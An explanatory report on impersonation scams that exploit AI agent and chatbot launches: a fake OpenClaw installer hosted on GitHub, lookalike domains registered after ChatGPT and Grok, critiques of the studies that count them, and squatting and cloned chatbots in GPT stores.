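# Impersonation scams around AI agent releases

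## How impersonation scams work and how they are counted

An impersonation scam is a fraud in which someone poses as a known product, company or person to obtain money, credentials or control of a computer. Scammers now exploit interest in AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks themselves, often with access to the user's files, accounts and command line. When a new agent becomes popular within days, strangers register its name as web addresses, apps, code repositories, social media accounts and crypto tokens. Many of these people have no criminal purpose, but some use the name to defraud people looking for the real product.

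In early February 2026, one person searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows". OpenClaw was an agent that had spread around the world in a few weeks and had already changed its name twice. Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* describes it as open-source software that runs on the user's own machine, where it can read and write files, run commands and connect to email and calendars. Bing's AI suggestion linked to a page, about a week old, on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. The account was named openclaw-installer. The user downloaded the program and ran it. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!*, the security firm's reconstruction of the case, reports that the program installed infostealers (malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and similar secrets) and a tool that routes an attacker's traffic through the victim's computer,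 so that a login with a stolen password seems to come from the password's owner. IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026) reports that the person who brought the case to Huntress was a technical user.

The attacker in this case needed only a free account on a platform the victim trusted, not a web address of their own. Most research on impersonation still concerns web addresses, and the vocabulary comes from that research.

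### Domain names and their imitations

An invented agent, Talvero, has its official site at talvero.example. (Nobody can register names ending in .example or .test, so they are safe to use for illustration.) The ending of a name is its top-level domain. For each ending, one organisation, the registry, keeps the master list of names; Verisign does this for .com. Registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap sell names to the public, first come, first served, and usually do not ask what right the buyer, called the registrant, has to the word. Once the name is on the registry's list, the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, can direct visitors to whatever machine the registrant chooses. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) reports that the .com list is updated every 60 seconds on average, so a name can be in use within minutes of its sale.

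The registrant can then add subdomains, which are further words in front of the name, as in docs.talvero.example. Creating one is free and only requires editing a record, and no registrar reviews the choice. A single "wildcard" record makes every possible subdomain work at once. The ending of an address and the word just before it show whose site it is, and the owner can put anything to the left of them, so a careful reader starts from the right.

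"Lookalike domain" is the general term for an address that resembles or contains a name its owner has no right to. The main types are these:

| Type | What the registrant does | Imitation of talvero.example |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | Registers a misspelling | tavlero.example |
| Combosquatting | Joins the intact name to another word | talvero-download.example |
| Changed ending | Keeps the name, takes another top-level domain | talvero.test |
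| Homograph | Swaps in a letter from another alphabet that looks the same | talvero.example, with a Cyrillic "a" |
| Levelsquatting | Puts the whole name in the subdomain of an unrelated address | talvero.example.setup-files.test |

Typosquatting works only when someone who knows the right address mistypes it. A homograph works even on people who read the address closely. *Privacy Risks of Cybersquatting Attacks* (Kolenbrander, Rheault and Michaels, 2026) gives the example of facebook.com with one Cyrillic letter, which looks identical on screen but is a separate domain. Combosquatting requires no typing or reading error. The victim only has to find the address plausible, which is easier for someone who has never seen the real one.

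Combosquatting is also far more common than typosquatting. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) found 2.7 million combosquatting domains in 468 billion DNS records from almost six years, about 100 times the number of typosquatting domains. The study covered 268 trademarks popular in the United States. Two in five of the combosquatting domains added a single word to the trademark, and the added words tended to relate to the brand's business.

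Nobody types a levelsquatting address by accident, so victims reach it through links. In *TL;DR Hazard*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) found 817,681 such addresses on only 64,124 registered domains, which shows how cheaply someone who buys one domain can create many addresses. In their tests, two mobile browsers and an old version of Internet Explorer cut off long addresses in a way that could mislead users. Those versions are out of date, but phone screens are still narrow, and *DomainLynx* (2024) also describes the technique as particularly effective on mobile devices. It includes an example of one address that combines a homograph, an added word, a subdomain and a changed ending.

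The same tricks work wherever a platform lets people choose a name. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024) traces them from web addresses through email, the package libraries programmers install code from, and mobile apps to stores for apps built on language models.

### Why a launch might help an impostor

Jai Minton, who wrote the Huntress report, told IT Brew that people get "FOMO" (fear of missing out), want to experiment, and "might just search for it" if they don't know how to get started. This remark includes most of the reasons to expect a release to help impostors. Each reason is a hypothesis that can be tested against the cases since 2022.

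One possible explanation for the fraud is demand, since many people spend a few days searching for a name they have never seen. If demand drives the fraud, domain registrations should rise and fall with public attention, and more of them should contain the correct spelling of the name than a misspelling. Another possible explanation is that no official address is familiar yet, so nobody has a bookmark, a habit or a saved password that would expose a copy. If this explains the fraud, skilled users should fall for copies too, and a product that changes its name should suffer more than one that keeps it.

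Search engines may also have too little history to rank a new product's official site well above a copy. They rely heavily on links and past behaviour, and a product a few weeks old has little of either, so the copy competes on nearly equal terms. The OpenClaw case fits this explanation less well than it first seems to, because the official project already had a very large following on GitHub and Bing's AI still put the copy on top. Huntress concluded that hosting the malware on GitHub had been enough to get it there. The copy may also have ranked well because it offered exactly what the user had typed, an installer for Windows.

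Haste is the hardest to test, because it requires knowing what the victim would have checked on a calmer day.

A rival explanation is that the launch matters rather little. The GitHub account behind the fake installer dated from September 2025 and showed no public activity until 30 January. The malicious program was originally named TradeAI.exe. In December, another account that Huntress suspects of spreading similar malware had offered a fake installer for ComfyUI, a different AI tool. This looks like an existing operation that changes which product it impersonates, and it would presumably have chosen another without OpenClaw. Both explanations can be true, but they differ on whether a better-managed launch would reduce fraud or only move it to the next product.

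### Who registers the names

Four kinds of registrant buy domain names that use or resemble a new product's name. Impostors use them to scam people. Resellers, or "domainers", hope to sell them at a profit and often park them in the meantime, which means holding them without real content and earning money from advertising. Others run an unofficial but working service under the product's name, such as a site that hosts the open-source agent for a monthly fee or a guide to installing it. Finally, brand owners buy lookalike names so that nobody else can, which is called defensive registration. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) cites research by Adjibi and colleagues that found that even Fortune 500 companies vary widely in how thoroughly they do this.

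*Squatspotting*, by Wung, Kranig and colleagues, is the most extensive attempt to sort lookalikes by purpose. It used data from September 2024 to collect 2,305,556 working domain names that resemble the addresses of 721 of the most visited websites. About 24% were parked. Another 10% hosted legitimate sites unconnected to the brand, such as a rainforest tour company whose address begins with "amazon". Around 1% belonged to the brand owner or led back to the brand's site. Only 5,739 names, about 0.25%, were classed as malicious, and most of those added words to the brand name. Nearly half of all the names showed no web page, so their purpose is unknown. The scheme has no separate category for unofficial working services, which users of a new AI tool may find hardest to tell from the real thing.

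Wung and colleagues conclude that the practice is mostly a grey-market business and only rarely an attack. That conclusion depends on parked domains being as harmless as they look. The security firm Infoblox visited parked domains from ordinary household connections and found that over 90% of visits ended at scams, malware, illegal content or unwanted subscriptions. Parking companies had sold the clicks to advertisers, who often resold them. Krebs on Security (2025) compares this with research from 2014, when the figure was under 5%. The sites showed a harmless page of links to visitors they recognised as scanners or users of commercial VPNs. Wung and colleagues took their screenshots with an automated browser, so some of the sites they classified as "parked" may have looked different to a person at home. On this evidence, resellers can send people to fraudsters without committing the fraud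 themselves.

Registration records seldom show which kind of registrant bought a domain name. Sommese and colleagues note that the registrant's details are typically redacted for privacy, and Wung and colleagues found public records for fewer than half of the domain names they studied. On the day of purchase, all four kinds of registrant can look the same because only the domain name, a date and an empty page are visible.

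### The instruments and what they miss

Kolenbrander and colleagues cite a 2024 count of some 30,000 typosquatting domains aimed at the 500 most visited sites. More than 10,000 of them, or about a third, were malicious, compared with a quarter of one percent in *Squatspotting*. The two counts cover different sets of names, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team looked for malicious domains.

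Most studies begin with a feed of newly registered domains, meaning names that first appeared recently. The usual way to build one is to compare each day's copy of a registry's list of domains, called the zone file, with the previous day's. Researchers can request these files through a service run by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) points out that most country-code endings do not take part. This is a serious gap for AI products, because .ai is Anguilla's country code.

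Names that come and go between two daily copies are also missing. Sommese and colleagues looked for them in the public logs of security certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections. Over three months they found 68,042 names that never appeared in any daily file, about 1% of the new names they observed. Of the 42,358 they could confirm, more than half were gone within six hours, and two large registrars told them that such names are most likely malicious. The Dutch registry, which has a record of every name under .nl, counted 334 such cases in the same period, but the researchers had found only 99 of them. One day of their feed overlapped with a commercial feed by about 60%, so a total from any single feed is a lower bound.

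Zone files also leave out subdomains, so levelsquatting does not show up in them. Researchers study it with passive DNS, a log of which names people looked up and what those names resolved to. Passive DNS can measure traffic without a visit to the site, but it reflects only the users of the monitored network. Kintis and colleagues drew their data from the largest internet provider in the United States. Du and colleagues relied mainly on Chinese data and warn that this may have affected which brands ranked highest. A name does not appear in the log until someone uses it, as *A Survey on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (2018) explains, and shared datasets usually do not record who made each lookup. Coverage can otherwise be very good. *How Ready Is DNS for an IPv6-Only World?* (2023) found that one large commercial dataset had included over 95% of existing domains on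 average since 2019. Lookups still cannot be counted as victims, because security scanners look names up too.

Most counts label an address malicious if it appears on a blocklist, a list of harmful addresses that browsers and networks refuse to open. Addresses tend to be added late. Kintis and colleagues found that a fifth of abusive combosquatting domains reached a public list almost 100 days after the first recorded lookup. Ten lists together flagged 5% of the very short-lived names in *DarkDNS*, and 94% of those entries came after the name was gone. The lists also disagree. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) tested 1.2 million domains against three large filtering services. At least one service blocked 5,784 of them, but all three blocked only seven. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free lists against a week of real traffic,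 and two of the lists had no matches in common.

In a crawl of an app store or code repository, a program downloads the listings and searches them for names or descriptions similar to those of a known product. The crawl records only what was listed that day, so it misses apps the store had already removed. A similar name alone does not prove fraud.

Security firms can draw on data from their customers' computers, the only source here that shows people encountering scams. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by members of Norton's research group, compared how often users were exposed to seven kinds of online scam. But people who buy protection are not a random sample, a blocked visit does not mean that anyone lost anything, and the firm publishing the figures also sells protection against scams. Huntress learned of the fake OpenClaw installer because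 it was monitoring the infected machine, but how many other people ran the program is unknown.

Some brand names also make impersonation domains harder to count. Kintis and colleagues excluded brands whose names are short or ordinary words, because a search for "cisco" also returns sanfrancisco.com. Searches for "Claude", a first name, and "Gemini", a constellation, can return similar false matches.

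### The pandemic domains of 2020

People were rushing to register domain names based on the news before AI products existed. Domain traders have long considered it good practice, and in 2008 a registrar filed a patent application on generating domain names from current events. The best-documented case is the COVID-19 pandemic. *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names* (Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues, 2021) searched nearly 99 million domains that were new between late December 2019 and September 2020 and found about 167,000 containing "covid" or "corona". Registrations of these names peaked around March 2020, roughly a month before the surge in infections that April. The researchers concluded that people were anticipating demand. A simpler explanation is that registrants were following the news, which was ahead of the case counts. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic on 11 March.

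The mix of registrants was similar to the one described above. About 77,000 of the names led to a working web server, and the team sampled 10,000 of those. About 21% were parked, 14% showed only the default page of a new installation, and 42% had real content. The team then read 1,000 sites with content more closely and found that about 70% concerned the pandemic, mostly with health information, tools or goods for sale.

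The share of sites counted as malicious depended almost entirely on the detection method. At least one scanner on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security products, flagged 6,362 of the 10,000 sites. A single scanner accounted for 6,256 of those flags, and the researchers suspected that it was only matching the keyword. When they counted only sites flagged by at least two scanners, 357 remained, roughly 4%. *Data-Driven Characterization and Detection of COVID-19 Themed Malicious Websites* (2021) also found that the date and size of the peak varied by source. One source showed a peak of 18,495 malicious sites on 25 March 2020, and another showed a peak of 3,981 on 20 March.

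The pandemic is an imperfect precedent in one respect, because nobody owned the word "covid" and so no company could object to a registration. Kawaoka and colleagues argue that brand names are easier to police because the rightful owner is known. A newly released agent has an owner, but in its first days few outsiders know who the owner is or which address belongs to them.

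## Lookalike domains after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at chat.openai.com on 30 November 2022, it did not buy chatgpt.com, the most obvious address for the product. Mike Santiago, who runs an online business site, heard the name in a YouTube video and bought the domain for $9.63. DomainGang's *ChatGPT.com* (2024) dates the purchase to launch day. Within a week the site was drawing 6,000 visitors a day, and Santiago soon sold the domain for $85,000 to Rick Latona, a domain investor who earned advertising revenue from the visitors. Domain Incite's *ChatGPT maker files UDRP on .com match* gives a later registration date, 13 December, but on either account the domain was still available on launch day.

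OpenAI needed months to obtain ChatGPT.com. It applied for a US trademark on "ChatGPT" on 27 December 2022, twelve days after an unrelated firm had applied to use the same word on merchandise. In March 2023 OpenAI filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles trademark owners' claims to domain names, and the domain's holder, Latona, settled for an undisclosed sum. Silver, in *OpenAI Secures ChatGPT.com*, noticed that the address was forwarding to OpenAI's site while the case was still officially open. Other imitations were harder to remove. In a petition of 16 March, reproduced in an earlier DomainGang post, OpenAI's general counsel asked for a faster trademark examination, saying that several internet service providers would not take down infringing material without proof of registration.

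People had registered "chatgpt" under 370 top-level domains by January 2023 and more than 530 by June 2024, according to *ChatGPT is now registered in over 530 extensions* (Hackney, 2024). Those figures cover only the exact word. Names that combine it with other text or put it in a subdomain are far more numerous, and nobody had tried to find them all for an AI product before.

### How ChatScam collected its names

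*ChatScam* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large measurement of these domains. The researchers worked with 114 DNS, a Chinese service that looks up addresses for internet users, and searched its passive DNS log from January 2022 to August 2023. The log covers about 550 million different names a day, too many to examine closely, so they narrowed them down in two stages.

The team started with six seed words: "chat", "gpt", "open" and "ai", from OpenAI and its product, and "claude" and "copilot", from rival assistants. A program added misspellings and versions with foreign letters, expanding the list to 11,170 entries. The team first kept every domain name that contained any entry. This left 3.6 billion names, most of them irrelevant because "ai", for example, also occurs in "air". The team then split each name into words, discarded Chinese syllables and words taken from well-known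 sites, and kept the names that still contained at least two of the keywords. They exempted names containing the foreign-letter versions from this test because such strings rarely arise by accident.

Finally, they removed everything under three official sites (openai.com, claude.ai and copilot.com). That left 1,357,638 complete addresses, including subdomains, under 119,907 registered domains. Because subdomains are free, the larger figure is a poor measure of how many people were involved.

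### What the 1.36 million names include

Liu and colleagues count every unauthorised use of the keywords as squatting and, based on OpenAI's brand guidelines, class all of it as malicious conduct. Their count therefore treats a phishing page, a parked name and a student's experiment alike. It includes openai.ru, which volunteers interested in OpenAI's research have run since 2016, and 5,375 names on Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and demonstrations. The researchers point out that some of those demonstrations could steal a visitor's credentials, but "chatgpt" in a demo's title is little evidence that it does so.

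The list of official sites was also very short. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and gives business customers addresses ending in openai.azure.com. Nothing in the published method would have removed these addresses. Some 409,000 of the names combine "open" and "ai", and 85% of those sit on domains among the world's 100,000 most popular. Microsoft's network hosted about 153,000 of all the names, nearly four times as many as the next network. Addresses belonging to paying customers of a licensed service may well make up a large part of the "squatting" total, but this is an inference because Liu and colleagues do not break these figures down.

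Several of the study's examples may not be impersonation. The researchers illustrate levelsquatting with an address that begins with chatgpt.com and ends in cas.ms. Microsoft uses cas.ms for a security product that routes employees' visits to outside sites through addresses of this form, so the example is probably a company protecting its staff. Another example, on a pornographic site, begins with "chaudee". Liu and colleagues read it as an attempt to exploit Claude's popularity, but "chaude" is French for "hot". The misspelling "cloude" turned up in 27,560 names, over twice as many as "claude", which suggests that the method was often matching the word "cloud". Of the registered domains, 1,249 came through MarkMonitor, a registrar that manages names for large companies. Some of these are probably defensive registrations, perhaps by OpenAI.

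Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 names and found no errors. That result is hard to reconcile with these examples unless they interpreted "related to ChatGPT" loosely.

Even specialists can get a product's official address wrong, so an ordinary user has little chance of recognising it in the first week after a launch. CircleID's *AI Tool Popularity*, an analysis by the domain data company WhoisXML API and a partner, counted 2,003 domains containing the names of eight AI tools and could trace fewer than 1% of them to the tools' developers. Almost nine in ten of those domains came from searches for "bard" or "motion" together with "ai", which match many things besides chatbots. The analysis also recorded Bank of America as the owner of the video company Runway's domain, because it looked up "runway.ml.com" instead of runwayml.com, and ml.com belongs to the bank's subsidiary Merrill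 Lynch.

### Traffic and registrations

The lookup counts in *ChatScam* contradict one another. Liu and colleagues report that 97.45% of the domain names received fewer than ten lookups, but also that 291,892 names, over a fifth of the total, received more than 100, and that 31,226 received more than 1,000. The last group alone would account for at least 31 million lookups. But their list of the ten busiest names gives each name's count and its share of all lookups, which implies a total of roughly 3.5 million. The 97.45% figure is much more likely to be right because it fits an average of two or three lookups per name over twenty months, in a log that records some 500 billion requests a day. Liu and colleagues also claim that 9.5 million of the names stayed active for over 100 days, which cannot be right because the study found only 1.36 million names.

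Liu and colleagues also found that lookups of these names rose 23.68-fold between ChatGPT's release and September 2023. Page views of the official site peaked in May, but lookups of the squatting names kept rising, which the researchers take as a sign of ChatGPT's lasting effect. Businesses adopting Azure's version during 2023 would have produced the same curve, so although the growth is probably real, it is poor evidence that more people were visiting impostors' pages.

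The registration dates are stronger evidence. In 59,084 of the registered domains, the keywords appear in the purchased part of the name, and 83.4% of these domains date from after ChatGPT's release. Only 23.4% of the domains with keywords just in their subdomains date from after the release, which is consistent with existing owners adding a fashionable word to sites they already had. The researchers could obtain registration data for only 57% of all the domains, but the missing records would have to be heavily skewed to produce a difference that large.

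Buyers registered 47.1% of the keyword domains in the three and a half months before GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, came out in March 2023, and 36.3% in the five and a half months after it. The daily rate was therefore about twice as high before the release as after it, although registrations spiked again in April and the latest purchases had less time to show up in the log. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that GPT-4 had the greater impact, but they base this on when names first appeared in the log, a count that also includes subdomains of existing sites and presumably cloud customers' addresses.

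Some of the purchases were plainly organised. Within half an hour, 16 names that appear to be variants of "chatgptplus", after the paid version of the chatbot, were bought through a single registrar. Some had a doubled letter. Privacy rules hide the buyer, so the timing and the shared registrar are the only evidence that one person or group was behind them. Misspellings like these were the exception. "Gpt" appears in 625,284 of the full names, while its most common misspelling, "gpot", appears in 10,640. False matches affect both figures, but the ratio of almost 60 to 1 is large enough to allow for many errors. This is consistent with impostors and resellers mainly targeting people who searched for the product or followed a link, and only rarely people who mistyped an address they knew.

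### What visitors would have found

By November 2023, about two thirds of the full names still led to a machine, but only 9.1% returned a web response and 5.3% (71,379) had meaningful content. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the abuse as "nascent", but the share with content could be low for other reasons. Addresses that programs use to reach a cloud service do not normally show visitors a page, and a phishing site that ran for a week in March would have disappeared long before a crawl in November. The share with content was also higher among registered domains, at 15.7%.

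Liu and colleagues state in their introduction that 20.93% of the names promoted gambling or pornography, but that counts only names with content, and the share of all names is 1.1%. One domain had 7,546 subdomains, each consisting of "chatgpt" and a number, and if all of them were online, they made up half of the gambling and pornography names. The researchers take the 7,725 lookups of this domain and its subdomains as evidence of a promotional effect. That is about one lookup per address, which a search engine's crawler alone could have generated.

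Only 1,571 names offered a working chat page, the study's closest evidence of impersonation as a user would experience it. Most of these sites were in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. They typically gave visitors a few free questions and then asked for money, and some claimed to pass the questions on to the official model. At least 47 used the same free template from GitHub. At least one site prompted visitors to download its client, which was malware. The team searched the chat pages for OpenAI's logo and other official images and found matches on 33. That is very few beside 1.36 million, but the count leaves out fake download pages with no chat box and sites that had already gone offline.

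### Registrations follow announcements

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked the same wave through newly registered domains. Its first study, from April 2023, reported that monthly registrations related to ChatGPT had risen 910% since November 2022. The increase is so large mostly because few people had used the word before the launch. The timing of the registrations is more informative, with more than 300 ChatGPT domains appearing shortly after Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023 that it was building the technology into its search engine, Bing.

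A longer study, Unit 42's *Scam Attacks Taking Advantage of the Popularity of the Generative AI Wave* (2024), searched a feed of more than 200,000 new domains a day for names containing words such as "chatgpt", "prompt" and "sora". It found an average of around 225 a day from November 2022. Registrations peaked at the Bing announcement, at the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and on 6 November 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT. In the week after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024, the rate reached about 760 a day. After the Bing announcement, buyers registered names that combined Microsoft's with ChatGPT's, and in November 2023 somebody registered a misspelling of "GPT store".

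The public could not yet use Sora in February 2024, so the buyers were responding to an announcement. The same happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI announced on 4 November 2023 and opened at first only to selected users of X. For *Can't stop the Grok*, Barnett (2023) searched the lists of names under more than 1,000 top-level domains five days after the announcement and found 1,292 domains beginning with "grok" whose records showed a 2023 registration date. Buyers had registered 1,078 of them, or 83%, between 4 and 8 November. They registered 360 on 5 November alone, whereas the most they had registered on any day that year before the announcement was five.

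Grok is a clearer case than ChatGPT because the search was narrow and domains containing the word had previously been registered at a low, steady rate. The word comes from a 1960s science fiction novel and was already in use. The true figures are probably higher, because the lists leave out country-code endings such as .ai and new names can take several days to appear. That delay may also explain why the spike seemed to end after 6 November. Like ChatGPT, Grok launched on a subdomain, grok.x.ai, so the address that outsiders would guess first was not the official one.

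Barnett also looked at about 360 of the "grok" domains that contained a relevant second word such as "ai", "bot" or "coin". Many showed advertising links or a sale notice. The highest asking price was $889,000, for a domain ending in "coins". More than 20 cryptocurrency sites were live. Some invited visitors to "invest" in Grok-related currencies, and many used xAI's branding, although the company had no such product. At least one other site distributed malware. Barnett works in brand protection and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check the registration dates in public records.

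These cases support part of the demand explanation. Registrations rise within a day or two of the news and fall when coverage fades, much as registrations of pandemic-related domains followed the headlines in 2020. Buyers act on the attention they expect, so registrations can rise before a product has users. However, registration dates don't show whether a buyer intended fraud or resale, because phishers and resellers have the same reason to register quickly.

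### How many of the names were harmful

Published estimates of the share of ChatGPT lookalike domains that are harmful range from about 4% to 78%. The lowest estimate from a security company came from Check Point Research (2023), which counted 13,296 new domains related to ChatGPT or OpenAI in the first four months of 2023 and called 4% of them "malicious or potentially malicious". Dark Reading's *How to Spot a ChatGPT Phishing Website* repeated the figure but omitted "potentially". The highest estimate came from *78% of domains containing the word "ChatGPT" are found to be malicious!* (2023), a post by the security vendor DNSSense.

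| Count | Names examined | What counted as harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | 13,296 new domains, January to April 2023 | "Malicious or potentially malicious" | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71,954 full names with web content | Marked malicious on VirusTotal | 4.4% |
| Unit 42 | New AI-related domains from November 2022 | Malware, phishing and similar, plus grayware | 28.75% |
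| DNSSense | 4,113 active domains containing "chatgpt" | "Potentially malicious" | 78% |

The last figure deserves little weight. DNSSense's automated system found malware on 30 of the 4,113 domains and classified nearly 2,000 as phishing, but DNSSense doesn't explain how the system identified phishing. The company's summary also puts the high-risk share at "almost 1 out of 4", although nearly half the domains were classified as phishing.

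Unit 42's figure of 28.75% is more careful but includes grayware, meaning sites and programs that are unwanted or misleading without being clearly malicious. The company does not publish the split, so the share of outright fraud could be much lower. It also says the figure is 22 times the rate for new domains in general, but that comparison depends on how the general rate was measured. The 28.75% average is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's keyword figures. The company labelled 76% of the names containing "gpt" suspicious. With that average, those names could make up at most 38% of the total, even if no other names were suspicious. Yet Unit 42 describes "gpt" as the most common keyword, and over 72% of all the names contained "gpt", "chatgpt" or a similar product word. The company may have averaged daily rates or counted "gpt" and "chatgpt" separately.

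Parked domains add to the uncertainty. Unit 42 describes nine, most of them combining Google's "Gemini" with words such as "agents", a pattern that became more prominent with the "claw" and "agent" registrations of 2026. They sent visitors through a changing series of redirects, so one visit might end at a legitimate site and the next at a page offering an ad blocker that inserted advertisements. Someone who checked these domains only once could reasonably have classified them as harmless, and Infoblox later found the same problem with parked domains generally.

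Liu and colleagues interpret the low number of flagged names as evidence that security companies were lagging behind. They state in their introduction that threat feeds had reported only 18% of the malicious names, but that figure does not appear in their detailed results. In those results, VirusTotal marks 3,157 names as malicious, and six public lists mark 3,792, all of them on a single list. Even with no overlap, the two groups would cover less than 10% of the names with content. The researchers had also defined all the names as abusive from the start. Security lists are supposed to leave out fan sites, demos and cloud customers, so a low rate is partly to be expected even from a good list. Impostors may well have gone undetected in 2023, but measuring how many would require a set of confirmed scam sites, which the researchers did not build.

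### The missing victims

Some of the sites were fraudulent. One site shown in Unit 42's 2023 study copied OpenAI's page and offered a ChatGPT download for Windows that installed a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. Another asked for card details to pay for a service that OpenAI offered free. A third used OpenAI's logo and Musk's name to advertise a $100 million cryptocurrency giveaway. According to the same study, most of the squatting domains Unit 42 had observed were hosting nothing malicious in early April 2023.

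The number of people who lost money or had their passwords stolen is unknown. Check Point Research mentions tens of thousands of attempts to reach malicious ChatGPT sites, and Unit 42 recorded up to 118 detections of malicious ChatGPT-related addresses a day among its customers, but neither figure is a count of victims. The traffic figures in Unit 42's 2024 study are also hard to use, because the shares of AI-related traffic it gives for well-known legitimate services (92.37%) and for 22 suspicious domains (16%) add up to more than 100% and so cannot belong to the same total.

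It is sometimes unclear who counts as a victim. Unit 42 followed a group of more than a dozen "chatgpt" domains aimed at Chinese users, all at one address in Hong Kong. The site let people ask ChatGPT two questions for free and then sold them credits. Nobody interviewed the customers, but those who could not reach the real service may have received roughly what they paid for. However, the operator could read every question, and the group's Android app asked for access to sensitive data on the phone. Liu and colleagues would count all the customers of such a site as deceived, while a fraud investigator might count only those whose data the operator misused.

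Domain counts also miss scams that don't use their own domain. Meta (2023) reported in May that its analysts had found around ten malware families posing as ChatGPT and similar tools since March, and that it had blocked more than 1,000 malicious links from being shared on its apps. Attackers hosted some of the malware on ordinary file-sharing services and distributed some as browser extensions through the official web stores.

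## Copycat apps and browser extensions, 2023 to 2026

The web address of a listing in an official app or browser extension store doesn't show who made the product, because every listing in Apple's App Store has an Apple address and every listing in the Chrome Web Store has a Google one. Visitors have to judge by the name, icon, star rating and position in the charts or search results. The developer chooses the name and icon, and can keep them unless a reviewer objects.

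Nielsen's *The Mac App Flea Market* compares searching for "AI chat" in the Mac App Store to walking through a market for counterfeit goods, because so many of the icons resemble ChatGPT's. A Slashdot discussion of the same title mentions dozens of such apps. One spelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the I, a homograph that uses only Latin letters. OpenAI offered its desktop app only on its own website, so even a careful search of the store could not find the original.

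Copycat apps and extensions can harm users in three ways. They may charge a high subscription for a service that is free or cheap elsewhere. They may collect users' conversations, searches or logins for the operator. They may also be malware that gives someone else control of the browser or computer. Phone apps run in a sandbox that limits their access to the rest of the device, and most known copycat phone apps make money from subscriptions. Browser extensions can read every page a user opens if the user grants permission, so data theft is the main concern with them.

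### Names and instructions in the chatbot stores

The largest comparison of listings, *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, published in November 2024, covers a third kind of store: OpenAI's GPT Store and its competitors. The researchers collected 785,129 apps from six of these stores, 662,294 of them from the GPT Store. An "app" here is usually a chatbot with a name, a public description and written instructions for the model. It takes minutes to make, and several apps can have the same name. Scammers later used OpenAI's version, custom GPTs, as lures.

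To find squatting, meaning an identical or slightly altered name, they took the 1,000 most popular apps from an outside ranking, generated variations of each name with 14 techniques, and searched the collection for matches. The techniques included misspellings, added words, emoji and reordering, such as "E·DALL" for "DALL·E". Reordering accounted for 3,294 of the 5,834 matches and added words for another 1,150, so misspellings were a minor technique, as they were among the ChatGPT domains.

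Many of these matches are probably coincidences. The most often duplicated name was "Prompt Engineer", shared by 214 other apps, and the next was "Translator", shared by 154. A developer could call a translation bot "Translator" without copying anyone. When the researchers dropped the most common names, 654 of the 1,000 popular apps and 2,871 squatting apps remained. Their headline figure for all six stores is 3,509, but they do not explain how it relates to the other totals.

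To find clones, they compared the apps' texts. The simplest test looked for identical descriptions or instructions. Another counted the single-character edits needed to turn one set of instructions into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Two texts counted as near-copies if they scored at least 0.95, which allows about 25 edits between texts of 500 characters. This test misses paraphrases, so the researchers also used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and flagged pairs whose lists were at least 95% similar.

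A chatbot's instructions are the part that most resembles source code, but only 42,544 apps, about 5% of the collection, had instructions long enough for the edit test. Identical text was much more common in descriptions (8,765 apps) than in instructions (1,058), and 209 apps shared both. In total, 9,614 apps had identical text in one or both, close to the 9,575 clones in the headline. Most of the study's "clones" therefore seem to be apps with copied descriptions, which may or may not behave like the originals.

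The comparison also cannot show which of two matching apps came first. The most used "clone" had 27.5 million conversations. The most used squatting app had almost 13 million, more than twice as many as "Image Generator", the busiest of ten apps that the GPT Store was recommending. Some of these clones and squatting apps may be the originals, or the same developer's app under a second account. The researchers could recognise a shared developer across stores only if the author names were identical.

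### Breaking the rules is not the same as fraud

The researchers then inspected random samples of 347 squatting apps and 370 clones by hand. They found that 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones broke the stores' usage policies. The paper gives the breakdown in percentages, from which the number of apps follows:

| Finding | Squatting apps (of 347) | Clones (of 370) |
|---|---|---|
| Steered users to sexual, violent or illegal content | 57 (16.4%) | 13 (3.5%) |
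| Encouraged users to break the rules | 7 (2%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Linked to an unknown website | 1 (0.3%) | None reported |
| Made fraudulent promises | None reported | 3 (0.8%) |
| All policy breaches | 65 (18.7%) | 18 (4.9%) |

The paper's abstract describes all of this as malicious behaviour, "including phishing, malware distribution, fake content dissemination, and aggressive ad injection". The detailed results include no confirmed malware or injected advertising, and the only sign of phishing is the unknown link. The three fraudulent clones promised something "fully automated with a high win rate".

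Usage policies mostly govern what an app may produce, whereas fraud depends on whether someone deceives the user for gain. A chatbot that writes pornography under a familiar name breaks the rules, but its users may be getting what they wanted. A word-for-word copy of a popular essay assistant can pass a policy check even if every user mistakes it for the original. The 18.7% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on fraud. The researchers also did not inspect a sample of ordinary apps, so it is unknown whether squatting apps broke the rules more often than other apps.

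The 227 apps that closely matched another app in name, description and instructions together are a better measure of deliberate imitation. For contrast, the paper cites a 2020 study of phone apps by Hu and colleagues. That study found 10,553 squatting apps aimed at the 500 most popular apps on Google Play, and classed more than 51% of the squatting apps as malicious. Part of the difference may be that phone apps contain code, which antivirus tools can scan and which can do more damage than written instructions.

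### The overpriced ChatGPT apps of 2023

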